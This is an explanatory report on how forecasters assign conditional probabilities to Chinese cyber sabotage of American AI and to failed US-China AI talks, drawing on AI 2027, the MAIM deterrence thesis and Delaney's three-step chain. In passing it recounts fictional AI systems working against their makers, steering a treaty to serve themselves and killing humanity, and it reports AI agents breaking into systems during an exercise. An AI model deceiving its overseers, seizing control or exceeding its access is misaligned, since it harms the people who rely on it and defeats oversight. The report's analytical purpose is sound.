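# Conditional scenario forecasts of Chinese cyber sabotage and failed diplomacy in an AI race: how the probabilities are justified

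## What a conditional scenario forecast is

A small number of forecasters try to work out how the competition between the United States and China to build more capable artificial intelligence (AI) might go. Many of them write a scenario, which is a described sequence of future events, and ask how likely each step is once the earlier ones have happened. A scenario is a scenario forecast if its authors say how likely it or its steps are. Two steps matter a great deal to governments. One is a Chinese cyber operation to damage, corrupt or delay American AI development, as distinct from stealing its results. The other is a failure by the two governments to agree on AI. Neither has a close historical precedent, so the probabilities are only as good as the reasoning behind them.

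### The storyline of *AI 2027*

The best-known example is *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025). Lead author Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher whose team works at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group. The scenario came out in April 2025, and people well outside the field read it, including Vice President JD Vance, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

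The story begins in mid-2025. The leading American company, OpenBrain, and its main Chinese rival, DeepCent, are both fictional. OpenBrain uses each of its AI systems to speed up research on the next. In mid-2026 the Chinese leadership begins to nationalize the country's AI research and gather its chips at a guarded site beside a nuclear power plant, but China has only about 12% of the world's AI computing power and its best models are about six months behind. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal the weights of OpenBrain's newest system, Agent-2. Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. The American President responds with cyberattacks on DeepCent, but the Chinese have already cut the guarded site off from outside networks, and the attacks do no serious immediate damage. Both countries reposition military forces around Taiwan.

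In *AI 2027*, AI systems dominate AI research by August, and the White House treats the race as a national security emergency. American officials draw up contingency plans, including one for physical attacks on Chinese data centers, and diplomats consider what an arms-control treaty for AI might look like. China has more reason to want a treaty because it fears losing, but its overtures to American diplomats "lead nowhere."

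The story splits into two endings in October 2027. A whistleblower has leaked evidence that Agent-4, the latest American system, may be working against its makers, and a committee of company and government officials votes on whether to keep using it. In the racing ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. China's leader offers large concessions in November for a treaty to pause development, but the President refuses because America is winning. The two countries strike a deal in 2029, but their AI systems have shaped it to serve themselves, and the successor system it produces kills humanity in 2030. In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to stop using Agent-4. By December 2027 the two countries are sabotaging each other's projects with partial success (DeepCent loses about a quarter of its speed), and their diplomats debate a pause, a merged project and an international regulator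 without agreeing on anything. The countries reach a treaty in July 2028, after their AI systems have bargained over it.

Chinese sabotage is a small part of the scenario. China's main operation is a theft, the United States commits the first act of sabotage, and sabotage by both sides appears in a footnote to the slowdown ending. Failed diplomacy is much more prominent, because in both endings the two governments have no agreement at the end of 2027.

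### Scenario, forecast and recommendation

A scenario describes what might follow from a premise, without necessarily claiming that any of it is likely. For example, AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) explores a world where three American companies stay within about a month of each other instead of one company dominating. A forecast adds a claim about likelihood. A recommendation is a claim about what somebody ought to do, and it can be excellent advice even if nobody is likely to take it.

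Kokotajlo and colleagues present *AI 2027* as a forecast. They call it their "best guess", say their goal is predictive accuracy, and state that it is not a recommendation. "Best guess" implies that the story is more likely than its rivals, but it doesn't give a probability. The two endings also have slightly different status. The team wrote the racing ending first, following what seemed most plausible to them. For the slowdown ending, they returned to the same branching point and asked what would most likely leave humans in control. The slowdown ending is therefore a conditional forecast of roughly how events would go if things turned out tolerably. They also say that they do not endorse many of the choices in either ending.

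In July 2026 the same group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040: Plan A*. In this story the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability in all strategically important fields, from 2030 to 2040. The group describes Plan A as "a recommendation, not a prediction," though it considers the plan plausible enough to aim for. Kokotajlo repeated that it is not a prediction later that month, in an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) wrote up for the 80,000 Hours podcast. Like *AI 2027*, Plan A is a detailed story in dated installments, with technical supplements. Readers can't tell from the prose of either story whether the group expected the events it describes, so they have to find where the group says so.

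The level of commitment in a forecast can vary from passage to passage. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, an essay about that forecast, Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, discusses what China might do if it learned that America would reach superintelligence three months ahead of it. It could give up, do something drastic such as attacking American data centers, or, in the best case, find an opening for a deal. He presents the deal as a scenario but doesn't forecast it, telling readers, "You can decide how likely you think that one is."

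### Conditional and joint probability

Take a traveler who has to change trains, with invented figures. Her first train runs late on 20% of days. When it is late she misses her connection 70% of the time, and when it is punctual she misses it 5% of the time. The 70% is a conditional probability, the probability of one event on the supposition that another has happened, and it is usual to write it P(miss given late). The probability that the train is late and she also misses the connection is a joint probability, and multiplication gives it:

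P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

Here that is 20% × 70% = 14%. Her overall chance of missing the connection is 14% + 80% × 5% = 18%, because she sometimes misses it even when the first train is on time. The direction of the condition also matters. If a friend hears only that she missed the connection, the probability that the first train was late is 14/18, or about 78%, not 70%.

Now take two states, again with invented figures. Suppose there is a 40% chance that one steals the other's model weights within a year, and a 50% chance that the victim responds to a theft with cyber sabotage. The joint probability of a theft followed by sabotage is 20%. If there is also a 10% chance of sabotage when no theft occurs, that adds 6 percentage points (60% × 10%), and the overall probability of sabotage is 26%. The 10%, 20%, 26% and 50% figures are all consistent, but a careless headline writer could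 present any of them as "the chance of sabotage."

Stating a forecast conditionally helps people see where they disagree. A security engineer who gives the theft only a 5% chance may still accept the 50% for what would follow it. Her joint probability is then 2.5% instead of 20%, and the dispute is entirely about how well companies guard their weights, not about how presidents behave when provoked.

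### Why authors work step by step

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote their scenario one period at a time, asking at each step what would happen next. They started with the period up to mid-2025 and continued until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the draft and started over, many times. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play out a crisis, and on comments from more than 100 readers.

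This method is useful because it places each choice in a specific situation. Whether the United States would accept a treaty to pause AI development is nearly unanswerable in the abstract, because the question covers a country that is three years ahead and one that is a week behind, a frightened public and an indifferent one. In the racing ending, the President's side leads by three months, most of the public favors talks, China is offering concessions it has never offered before, and the company's leadership asks why anyone would stop while winning. People who know how presidents decide can have a view on whether a president would accept a treaty in those conditions. The theft is also set in a specific situation. Chinese leaders in the story expect that they can steal weights perhaps only once, since OpenBrain will notice and tighten its security, so they have to choose between taking Agent-1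 now and waiting for a better model that may be out of reach. Asking only whether China will steal American AI would not bring out that dilemma.

A judgment about a described situation holds only for that situation, and by the time the treaty question comes up in November 2027, the situation includes dozens of earlier guesses. If several of them are wrong, the judgment about the President may be sound for the scenario but not apply to what actually happens. *AI 2027* describes its forecast through 2026 as much better grounded than the rest, and compares forecasting the period after October 2027 to predicting the moves of a far stronger chess player. The support also varies by topic. *My Takeaways From AI 2027* credits the research supplements with turning a "cool story" into a serious contribution, and lists five of them, on computing power, timelines, the speed of takeoff, the goals of AI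 systems, and security, but none on diplomacy.

### The likeliest step and the probable path

A story can follow only one course at a time. When forecasters write that the President orders cyberattacks after the theft, they presumably consider this the most likely next step, but they may still think it probably won't happen. Suppose (the figures are invented) that they give 40% to cyberattacks, 35% to sanctions and expulsions, and 25% to no visible response. They put the cyberattacks in the story because they are the most likely of the three, even though the forecasters see a 60% chance that they will not happen.

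The title of *AI 2027* is an example of this. In a November 2025 note, *AI 2027* explains that 2027 was its authors' modal year for artificial general intelligence, the single year they thought most likely. Their medians, the dates by which they gave it an even chance of having arrived, were somewhat later. So each of them thought it would probably arrive later than it does in the story. The most likely year is a reasonable choice for a story that needs dates, but many readers took the title to mean "we expect this by 2027," and the note is meant to prevent that misunderstanding.

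The gap widens as steps accumulate. Imagine a story of three steps: a theft of weights, a retaliatory cyberattack, and a collapse of talks. Give each an illustrative probability of 60% once the earlier ones have happened, so that each is clearly the likeliest thing at its point in the story. The whole path then has a probability of

0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216

or about 22%. If each step can only happen or not happen, and the odds are 60 to 40 at every fork, there are eight possible paths and this one is the likeliest of them. It also fails to occur almost four times in five. An author can honestly call such a story a best guess and honestly bet against it.

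Choosing the most likely step every time does not even guarantee the most likely story. Suppose, again with invented figures, that there is a 60% chance that the two governments open talks. If they do, the most likely result is a freeze on new systems, at 40%, with the rest split between a partial deal and a breakdown. If they do not, an unrestrained race follows with 90% probability. An author who picks the most likely step each time will write talks and then a freeze, which has a probability of 24%, even though the path with no talks and a race has a probability of 36%. Anyone who writes strictly forward can make this mistake, which is a good reason to go back to the beginning repeatedly, as Kokotajlo and his co-authors did.

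A single event in a scenario can be far more probable than the whole scenario, because it can also happen in other ways. In both endings of *AI 2027*, for example, the US and Chinese governments have no agreement at the end of 2027. Someone who finds both endings far-fetched could still think the lack of an agreement very likely.

### Learning that talks failed, and making them fail

The question "If talks fail, how likely is Chinese sabotage?" can be about what to expect on learning that talks have failed, or about what would result if someone made them fail, such as a president who walks out for domestic political reasons. The answers can differ widely because news of a failure is also evidence about its cause.

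An example with invented figures shows by how much. Suppose outsiders cannot tell whether the Chinese leadership deeply distrusts Washington, and give each possibility 50%. If the leadership is distrustful, talks fail 90% of the time and sabotage occurs 60% of the time. If it is more trusting, talks fail 30% of the time and sabotage occurs 10% of the time. Suppose also that sabotage depends only on this distrust, not on the talks.

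An analyst now learns that talks have failed. Failure is three times as common under a distrustful leadership, so she raises her probability of distrust from 50% to 75%, and her probability of sabotage comes to 75% × 60% + 25% × 10%, or 47.5%. Had she learned that talks succeeded, the same calculation would have given about 16%. That figure is about two thirds lower because success is evidence of a less distrustful leadership. If a president wrecks the talks on a whim, the failure is no evidence about Beijing's distrust, so distrust stays at 50% and sabotage at 35%. Sabotage would also be at 35% if he somehow forced the talks to succeed. The analyst's figures are correct as predictions, but they would badly mislead an official who wanted to know how much a treaty would reduce the risk of sabotage.

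Assuming that talks have no effect makes the point clearer, but in reality a failed negotiation might well push a country that is losing the race toward something drastic. An official needs to know how large that effect would be, but a probability conditioned on learning that talks failed mixes it with everything else the failure reveals. Statisticians who study causes distinguish the two by writing P(B given do(A)) for the probability of B when someone brings A about.

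Scenario writers seldom say which of the two kinds they mean. *AI 2027* mostly reads as the learning kind, since each step follows from the situation before it and keeps that situation's causes in place. *Plan A* is mostly the other kind. Alexander, who contributed some of its writing, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that America is wise in the story "by narrative fiat" while its rivals "still have to behave in believable ways." *Plan A* sets the American choices by hand and then forecasts the Chinese reply. It argues that China could plausibly accept a joint regulatory regime, because China shares many American worries about AI and because an enforced tie is a good result for the side that is behind.

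That is useful to a president deciding whether to make the offer, but assuming the offer by fiat does not show how likely any president is to make it. A reader commenting under the AI Futures Project's announcement raised this objection. The reader said the plan seems to assume that by 2028 American leaders will see AI as the AI safety community does, as a race to superintelligence inseparable from relations with China, and that this idea still sounds absurd to a typical presidential candidate.

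## What counts as cyber sabotage and as failed diplomacy

The probabilities of Chinese cyber sabotage and failed diplomacy depend heavily on how the terms are defined. Two analysts who agree about everything China is likely to do can still give very different probabilities for "Chinese sabotage of American AI" if one counts every break-in at an AI company and the other counts only attacks that set a company back by months. "Failed diplomacy" is also ambiguous, because it can mean that nobody is talking or that there is no treaty with inspectors.

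### From theft to a stated delay

Strictly speaking, stealing information is not cyber sabotage, but people use the term, or the looser "cyberattack," for at least six different events.

| Event | What has to happen | What else it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of information | Someone working for China copies model weights, code or plans | Nothing else in this table |
| Pre-positioning | Someone working for China gains and keeps access in peacetime that would allow disruption later | Nothing else in this table |
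| Attempted disruption | China launches an operation meant to damage, corrupt or delay American AI work | Nothing else in this table |
| Successful disruption | The operation does some of the harm that China intended | An attempt |
| Disruption with a stated delay | The harm sets a project back by, say, three months or more | A success and an attempt |
| Publicly attributed disruption | A named authority publicly blames Beijing for a disruption or an attempt at one | An attempt, if the authority is right |

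Theft and pre-positioning are the least demanding, but neither implies the other. A thief can copy a file and leave, and an intruder can keep access for years without breaking anything, as American agencies say the Chinese group Volt Typhoon did in American infrastructure. Attempted disruption does not imply pre-positioning either, because an insider could do the damage, or attackers could break in and strike on the same day.

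A delay requires a successful attack, and a successful attack requires an attempt, so a delay cannot be more probable than a success, or a success more probable than an attempt. Suppose, with invented figures, that an analyst sees a 40% chance of an attempt by the end of 2028, a 50% chance that an attempt would succeed, a 25% chance that a success would cause a delay of three months or more, and a 40% chance that the American government would publicly blame Beijing after such a delay. Her probabilities are then 40% for an attempt, 20% for a success, 5% for the delay and 2% for the delay with a public accusation. The first is twenty times the last, although all four reflect the same view of China.

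Public attribution does not have to come at the end of that chain. A government can blame Beijing for an attack that failed, keep quiet about one that succeeded, or accuse the wrong country. It can also accuse Chinese companies without accusing the Chinese state. In December 2026 China's commerce ministry complained that the US Treasury had no facts to support the trade-secret theft claims behind its sanctions on Chinese AI start-ups and investment firms, according to *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’*, a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Those sanctions are an official public accusation, but of theft rather than sabotage, and the ministry describes their targets as firms.

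A judge has to estimate how much an attack delayed a project, because nobody can observe when the project would have finished without it. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, for example, sabotage slows DeepCent by about a quarter. At that rate the company completes nine months of work in a year, so it is three months behind after one year of sabotage and six months behind after two. Whether the campaign counts therefore depends on the threshold for delay and on when the judge makes the estimate.

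### The MAIM thesis and its escalation ladder

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) contains the best-known ranking of hostile acts against AI projects. The lowest level is espionage against developers' communications, devices and buildings. The second is covert sabotage, such as degrading a training run, the long computation that produces a model. The third is overt cyberattacks on data centers or their power plants, and the fourth is physical attacks on the same places. The highest level is broader hostilities, which include attacks on many data centers at once and threats against things unrelated to AI.

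The ladder classes the theft of model weights as covert sabotage, not espionage. An analyst who used this definition would therefore count the Chinese theft of Agent-2 in *AI 2027* as sabotage and give sabotage a higher probability. The classification has some logic, since a rival who copies the weights removes part of the leader's advantage. But the theft does not slow the leader's own work, so a forecast about setbacks to American AI should leave it out.

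The ladder is part of an argument about deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, which holds that states will sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance and that this threat deters such bids. Hendrycks and his co-authors modeled the name on mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side dares to strike first. They argue that states have a reason to stop any rival from building superintelligence, because a state that kept control of it could impose its will on every other state, and a state that lost control of it would endanger everyone.

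They also have the means, Hendrycks and colleagues argue, because a large AI project is very hard to protect. No one can currently defend an above-ground data center against hypersonic missiles. Building underground could take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to hundreds of billions of dollars, and the project would still be vulnerable to insiders and hackers. A government that understands this should expect to lose its project before completing it, and so should not make the bid. For this to work, both sides need to recognize the situation, but they don't need to negotiate a treaty.

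Hendrycks and colleagues believe that MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers. Their thesis implies a high conditional probability of sabotage given an all-out bid for dominance. Sabotage could still be unlikely overall, because if the threat works, nobody makes the bid. To use invented figures, if the chance of a bid is 10% and the chance of sabotage after a bid is 90%, the chance of both is 9%. Counting attacks isn't enough to test this, because the thesis is consistent with years without attacks and with a wave of attacks on a project that went ahead anyway.

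The claim that sabotage is easy is open to doubt. The main precedent in *Superintelligence Strategy* is Stuxnet, the malicious software aimed at Iran's nuclear enrichment program, and a single attack on a different kind of target is weak evidence. Kokotajlo and colleagues instead assume in *AI 2027* that American cyberattacks on an isolated Chinese site would do no serious immediate damage.

Secrecy also conflicts with deterrence, because a threat deters only people who know about it. Hendrycks and colleagues want each side's readiness to attack to be common knowledge. Yet they also favor attacks that leave few visible signs, and they note that training runs are unpredictable enough to hide sabotage. A company that blames a poor result on bad luck won't know it has been warned. The attacks that carry the least diplomatic risk for China are therefore also the least likely to meet a definition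 that requires public attribution.

### Five awkward cases

In November 2025 the American AI company Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used its model Claude in an espionage campaign against about thirty organizations, and had broken into a few of them. The attackers wanted information, so this was theft, not sabotage. They used an American AI system as a tool and were not trying to slow its development. The accusation came from a company, so it would not satisfy a question that required one from the American government. The campaign could still be described as a Chinese cyberattack involving American AI, and someone settling a loosely worded question might answer yes because of it.

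Slow corruption of data is harder to judge. If somebody gradually alters the data that an American company uses for training, and the resulting model is slightly worse than its makers hoped, an attempt has clearly happened. Whether it succeeded may stay uncertain for years, because models also disappoint for innocent reasons. The tampering might happen in 2027, the model come out in 2028 and engineers find the problem in 2029, so a forecast of Chinese sabotage "by the end of 2028" has to specify which date counts. The date of the act is the best choice, since the date of discovery depends on the victim's luck and skill, but the judge then has to wait well past the deadline before ruling.

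The difficulty with criminal proxies is deciding how much state involvement to require. Suppose a gang locks an American AI company's computers and demands a ransom. Chinese officials may have ordered the attack, paid for it, known about it and done nothing, or known nothing. Counting attacks that officials merely knew about would bring a good deal of ordinary crime into the forecast, but outsiders would almost never see the proof if a written order were required. A workable standard is that the state ordered the operation or knowingly paid for it, although a judge will usually have to infer this from circumstantial evidence.

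During a war over Taiwan, Chinese forces might disrupt American power and communications and stop AI work for weeks. That would sabotage American AI in effect, even if it was meant only as an ordinary act of war against a grid that AI companies happen to use. The war would also threaten the supply of advanced chips, much of which comes from Taiwan, so it would be very hard to tell how much of the delay the hackers caused. An analyst who counts wartime attacks has to include her estimate of the probability of war, so her final number may mostly reflect her views on Taiwan instead of her views on the AI race.

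The last case is an accident. In 2026 nearly 700 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise. They ran on OpenAI models, and Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. If a Chinese company's agent broke into an American laboratory without orders from anyone, the break-in would not be sabotage, because nobody meant to do harm. But the victim might not know that. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, says it is unclear how either government would assure the other that it was not carrying out a deliberate attack. The two governments have begun to discuss this problem.

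### Five meanings of failed diplomacy

Diplomatic failure means that, by a stated date, the two governments have not reached an agreement that meets a stated standard. People use the phrase for several situations. The governments may hold no talks, or talk and agree on nothing. They may issue only a vague, non-binding statement of shared aims. They may agree to limit AI development when neither can verify that the other is complying, or sign a verified limit that one of them later breaks.

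A stricter definition of sabotage lowers its probability, but a stricter standard for an agreement raises the probability of failure, because more outcomes fall short of it. The two governments have already satisfied a standard that only requires officials to meet, but failure is close to certain for the next few years if the standard is a verified limit. The Straits Times quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, as calling an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future."

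Diplomatic failure is a poor condition for a forecast if it is almost certain, because it can hardly change the probability of sabotage, however strongly an analyst believes that failed talks provoke attacks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she puts the chance of failure at 98% and the chance of sabotage at 10%. If all the sabotage happens in cases where diplomacy fails, the probability of sabotage given failure is 10/98, or 10.2%. If sabotage instead happens in every case where diplomacy succeeds, the probability given failure is 8/98, or 8.2%.

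An agreement that one side later breaks counts as a success when it is signed and as a failure after the breach, so the classification depends on the date. The breach may itself be an act of sabotage. If the two countries promise to leave each other's AI projects alone and China then attacks one, a careless definition would count diplomacy as having failed because of the sabotage. That would raise the probability of sabotage given failure without providing any evidence of how China responds when talks fail. The remedy is to judge whether diplomacy has failed as of a fixed date, and to count only sabotage that comes afterward.

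### The record of US-China talks since 2024

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI and announced no agreement, so the meeting is a clear case of talks without agreement. That November, President Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that the decision to use nuclear weapons must stay in human hands, as the Czech Centrum.cz article *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes. This counts only as a vague statement, because it covered one military use of AI, set no limit on AI development and included no provision for verification.

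The next talks took place in September 2026, under President Donald Trump, as part of the two countries' trade negotiations. China's commerce ministry called them the "first dialogue" on AI under that arrangement, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi's state visit to Washington the same month, the two governments announced a continuing dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

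The United States and China gave their AI dialogue different names. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), an article on ChinaTechNews.com, quotes both official texts, in which the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese State Council a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue." The White House said that the two leaders had agreed on the term "super intelligence," according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but *Urgent* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, uses "artificial intelligence." Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI of every kind, so a question about whether the two countries will reach "an agreement on superintelligence" could resolve yes because of a deal about ordinary chatbots.

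The September agreement commits both governments to set up a line for reporting incidents. That makes it firmer than a vague statement, but it is much weaker than a verified limit because it does not restrict what anyone may build. Its details were also missing. One investor told the news agency AFP, which wrote the Straits Times article, that the real questions were whether the text defined an "incident" and who would sit at each end of the line. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling each other. A commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, listed similar gaps, including how quickly a government must report and what happens if it doesn't.

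On November 10 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, described plans for the dialogue and the channel but did not say whether the channel was working, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

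VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement from the talks contained the agreement to keep military AI under human control. China's foreign ministry wrote that the two countries should keep AI under human control but mentioned no specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reported that neither government has explained how the rule would work. The agreement could generously be read as another vague statement, but on a strict reading it is an American official's account of a conversation and should not count for a question that requires a published text.

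Whether the follow-up exchange met its deadline can depend on how the deadline is worded. The White House promised the exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese government "in November 2026." A report on a Taiwanese news site, 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, gives the agreed deadline as the fourth quarter and the meeting date as November 27. No account of a meeting on that day seems to have appeared by early December. If the meeting was delayed until December, the governments would have missed the deadline in their own announcements but met the one in the Taiwanese report. Someone could also argue that they met the deadline at the Shenzhen summit, since Bessent had said beforehand that the summit would advance the new dialogue, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

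By the end of November 2026, diplomacy had failed if success requires a verified limit, but not if talks or a published agreement of any kind are enough. There was little sign of movement toward a verified limit. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official cited by VOA, thinks September's modest results may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow.

### A question that a judge could settle

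"China sabotages US AI after diplomacy fails" gives no date, no threshold and no judge. It also leaves open whose hackers count, what they have to be trying to do, and what would count as success for the diplomats. Here is one way to fill the gaps:

> Suppose that on December 31, 2027, the American and Chinese governments have no written agreement in force that limits AI development in both countries and lets each verify the other's compliance. Will a computer operation in 2028 that the Chinese state ordered or knowingly paid for to set back American AI development delay the next flagship model of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google by at least three months? A panel of three experts, whom the forecasters name in advance, will rule by majority on December 31, 2029, using public evidence. The panel will answer yes if it thinks that all parts of the event more likely than not occurred. Operations after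 open fighting begins between the two countries do not count. If a qualifying agreement is in force on December 31, 2027, the panel will annul the question.

The extra year before the ruling gives investigators time to find slow tampering. The exclusion for open fighting keeps the forecast largely separate from the question of a war over Taiwan, and the wording about ordering and paying determines when attacks by criminal gangs count. Theft of model weights does not count, however damaging it is.

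An official American accusation would be a simpler test than a panel's ruling, but the government might stay silent to protect its sources or accuse China for political reasons. A panel can weigh the evidence itself, but only what is public, so its answer will be no if nobody detects the attack.

Because diplomacy counts as failed unless there is a verified limit, the condition will very probably hold, and the forecast will be almost the same as an unconditional forecast of sabotage in 2028. To learn how failed talks affect the risk, a forecaster would need a standard that the governments have a real chance of meeting or missing. One candidate is whether the incident channel is working by the end of 2027, with published rules on what each side must report.

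## How the steps are multiplied, and what the product means

Once forecasters have defined sabotage and failed diplomacy, they can assign a probability to each step and multiply the probabilities. Most mistakes come from misunderstanding what these probabilities describe, not from the arithmetic. A real forecast helps show what they describe. In December 2025 a researcher published a three-step forecast of Chinese attacks on American AI, with a probability and a list of reasons for each step.

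### The chain rule

The chain rule extends the multiplication rule for two events to any number of them, by making each new probability conditional on everything before it. For three events,

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

The rule for three events comes from applying the two-event rule twice, with "A and B" treated as a single event. A fourth event would need its probability given A, B and C, and each further step adds another condition. Anyone estimating the tenth step of a scenario has to imagine a world in which the first nine have already happened.

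The rule holds whether or not the events influence one another. A common shortcut is to multiply the overall probabilities, P(A) × P(B) × P(C). This is safe when the events are independent, meaning that learning about some of them does not change the probability of the others. The shortcut underestimates the probability of both A and B happening if A makes B more likely, and overestimates it if A makes B less likely.

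### Delaney's three steps

Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, breaks the MAIM thesis into three premises in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (2025). ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. This report calls the three premises fear, delay and retreat. Delaney assumes that the United States is ahead and China is the attacker, though he thinks the same logic would apply with the roles reversed or with Russia in China's place.

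| Step | What has to happen | Delaney's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Fear | China expects to be almost totally disempowered if the United States alone develops superintelligence | About 70% |
| Delay | Given the fear, Chinese attacks delay American AI development by at least six months | About 60% |
| Retreat | Given the fear and the delay, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war | About 60% |

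The chain rule gives

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.252

which Delaney reports as about 25%. Picture 1,000 possible futures. China fears disempowerment in 700 of them. Its attacks cause the delay in 60% of those, or 420, and the United States backs down in 60% of the 420, or 252. Of the other futures, 300 have no fear, 280 have fear but no such delay, and 168 have a delay after which the United States refuses to back down.

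The decimal place in the product means little. If all three of Delaney's figures were five points too high, the correct product would be about 20%, and if they were all five points too low, it would be about 32%.

**Fear.** Delaney uses "disempowered" to mean that the Communist Party loses power or that China stops being a great power. He expects China to fear this mainly because AI systems may start to automate AI research, which could quickly turn a small lead into military dominance that no rival can challenge. A superintelligence that escaped American control would be no better for China. He also expects Chinese intelligence to follow American progress closely and the takeoff to last months or years, long enough for Beijing to notice. Dan Hendrycks and Adam Khoja argue more strongly, in AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, that powerful states would see a rival's sole access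 to superintelligence as an imminent threat to their existence.

The main reason for doubt is that even a superintelligence might fail to disable every Chinese nuclear warhead, and a few dozen survivors could be enough to deter the United States. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, an earlier article Delaney wrote with his colleague Peter Wildeford, adds that there may never be a large gap in capabilities. It notes that China was then only about six months behind and could probably steal a leading model if it wanted to. Delaney also thinks that influential people in China are more skeptical than Americans that today's language models will lead to superintelligence, and that talk of total dominance may sound too futuristic to the Chinese establishment.

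One commenter on Delaney's original post gave 90% instead of 70%, arguing that AI that can hack on its own or help make biological weapons will alarm Beijing long before superintelligence arrives. Another reader thought 70% was much too high, picturing the leadership as a group of old party officials whose technology executives will always be able to tell them that China is only slightly behind.

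**Delay.** Delaney argues that governments put their own survival first, and that China would not trust the United States to leave it alone after winning. Nobody could enforce an American promise to do so once the United States was dominant. But Chinese leaders may hold back because they fear retaliation or think they can stay close enough behind to be safe. They may also never see an obvious moment to attack, because the United States could approach superintelligence in many small steps. In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article, a reader defending the MAIM thesis answered that fully automated AI research could serve as the red line, since it would probably take months and rivals could detect it. Delaney considers the strategic case for attacking strong, but thinks a government could find it psychologically and institutionally difficult to begin.

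**Retreat.** Delaney argues that Americans care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world, and that a settlement that left both countries as major powers would satisfy most American aims. If China were frightened enough to attack, it would probably also agree to limit its own AI development, which would make a settlement easier to accept. But hawks in Washington could portray a settlement as surrender. American leaders might also think China was bluffing, or continue developing AI in underground data centers.

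Some of these doubts about a retreat conflict with the definition of the delay step. By the time the United States has to choose whether to back down, Chinese attacks have already delayed American AI by at least six months. It would be strange to call that a bluff, and the attacks have clearly had some effect, even if the Americans hope to recover underground. Delaney's explanation of his 60% for a retreat also starts from his expectation that a determined China could sabotage American AI "somewhat effectively" without nuclear weapons, which is a reason to expect the delay but little evidence of how Washington would react to it.

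Delaney may therefore have estimated the chance of a retreat without fully supposing that the delay had happened. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith warned of this problem in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), which sets out an earlier chain of premises about AI systems seizing power. He notes that people can find it hard to imagine updating on the truth of previous premises, and so may treat the premises as less correlated than they are. Fully supposing the delay might raise Delaney's 60%, because a threat that has already come true is more frightening, but it could also lower the figure if six months of attacks made Americans too angry to compromise.

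### What the 25% describes

Delaney's 25% is the probability of a delay followed by an American retreat, though he describes it as the chance that these dynamics "will slow AI development by at least six months." The six-month delay is already part of his second premise, so his figures for fear and delay give it a probability of 70% × 60% = 42%.

He may have been treating the delay step as an attempt and leaving its success to the retreat step, which would explain why he discusses there whether attacks would work. Or he may have meant the longer slowdown that a settlement would bring, since he adds that the delay could well be much longer than six months. Under his definitions as written, the probability that Chinese attacks will delay the United States by six months is still 42%.

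Sabotage with failed diplomacy is a different outcome again. The nearest match in Delaney's chain is a delay after which the United States does not back down:

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.168

or 16.8%. The match is rough, because backing down and reaching an agreement are not the same thing. Delaney himself points out that the United States could slow down and say that it was doing so because of its own safety worries. In that case it would have retreated, but diplomats would have nothing to show for it. The date also matters. If a judge looks at diplomacy on the eve of the attacks, it has failed in nearly all of the 42%, since China would hardly sabotage a country that had just accepted verified limits. The 16.8% is the better match if the judge waits to see whether a settlement follows.

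None of these numbers is a probability of cyber sabotage. Delaney's list of possible Chinese actions ranges from cyberattacks to nuclear detonations, and any of them would satisfy his second premise if it caused the delay. He thinks the milder actions are much more likely, so cyberattacks probably account for a good part of his 60%, but he does not say how much. His 42% is an upper limit on the probability that a fearful China causes the six-month delay by cyberattacks alone. Attempted cyber sabotage could be more likely than that, because many attempts might cause no such delay.

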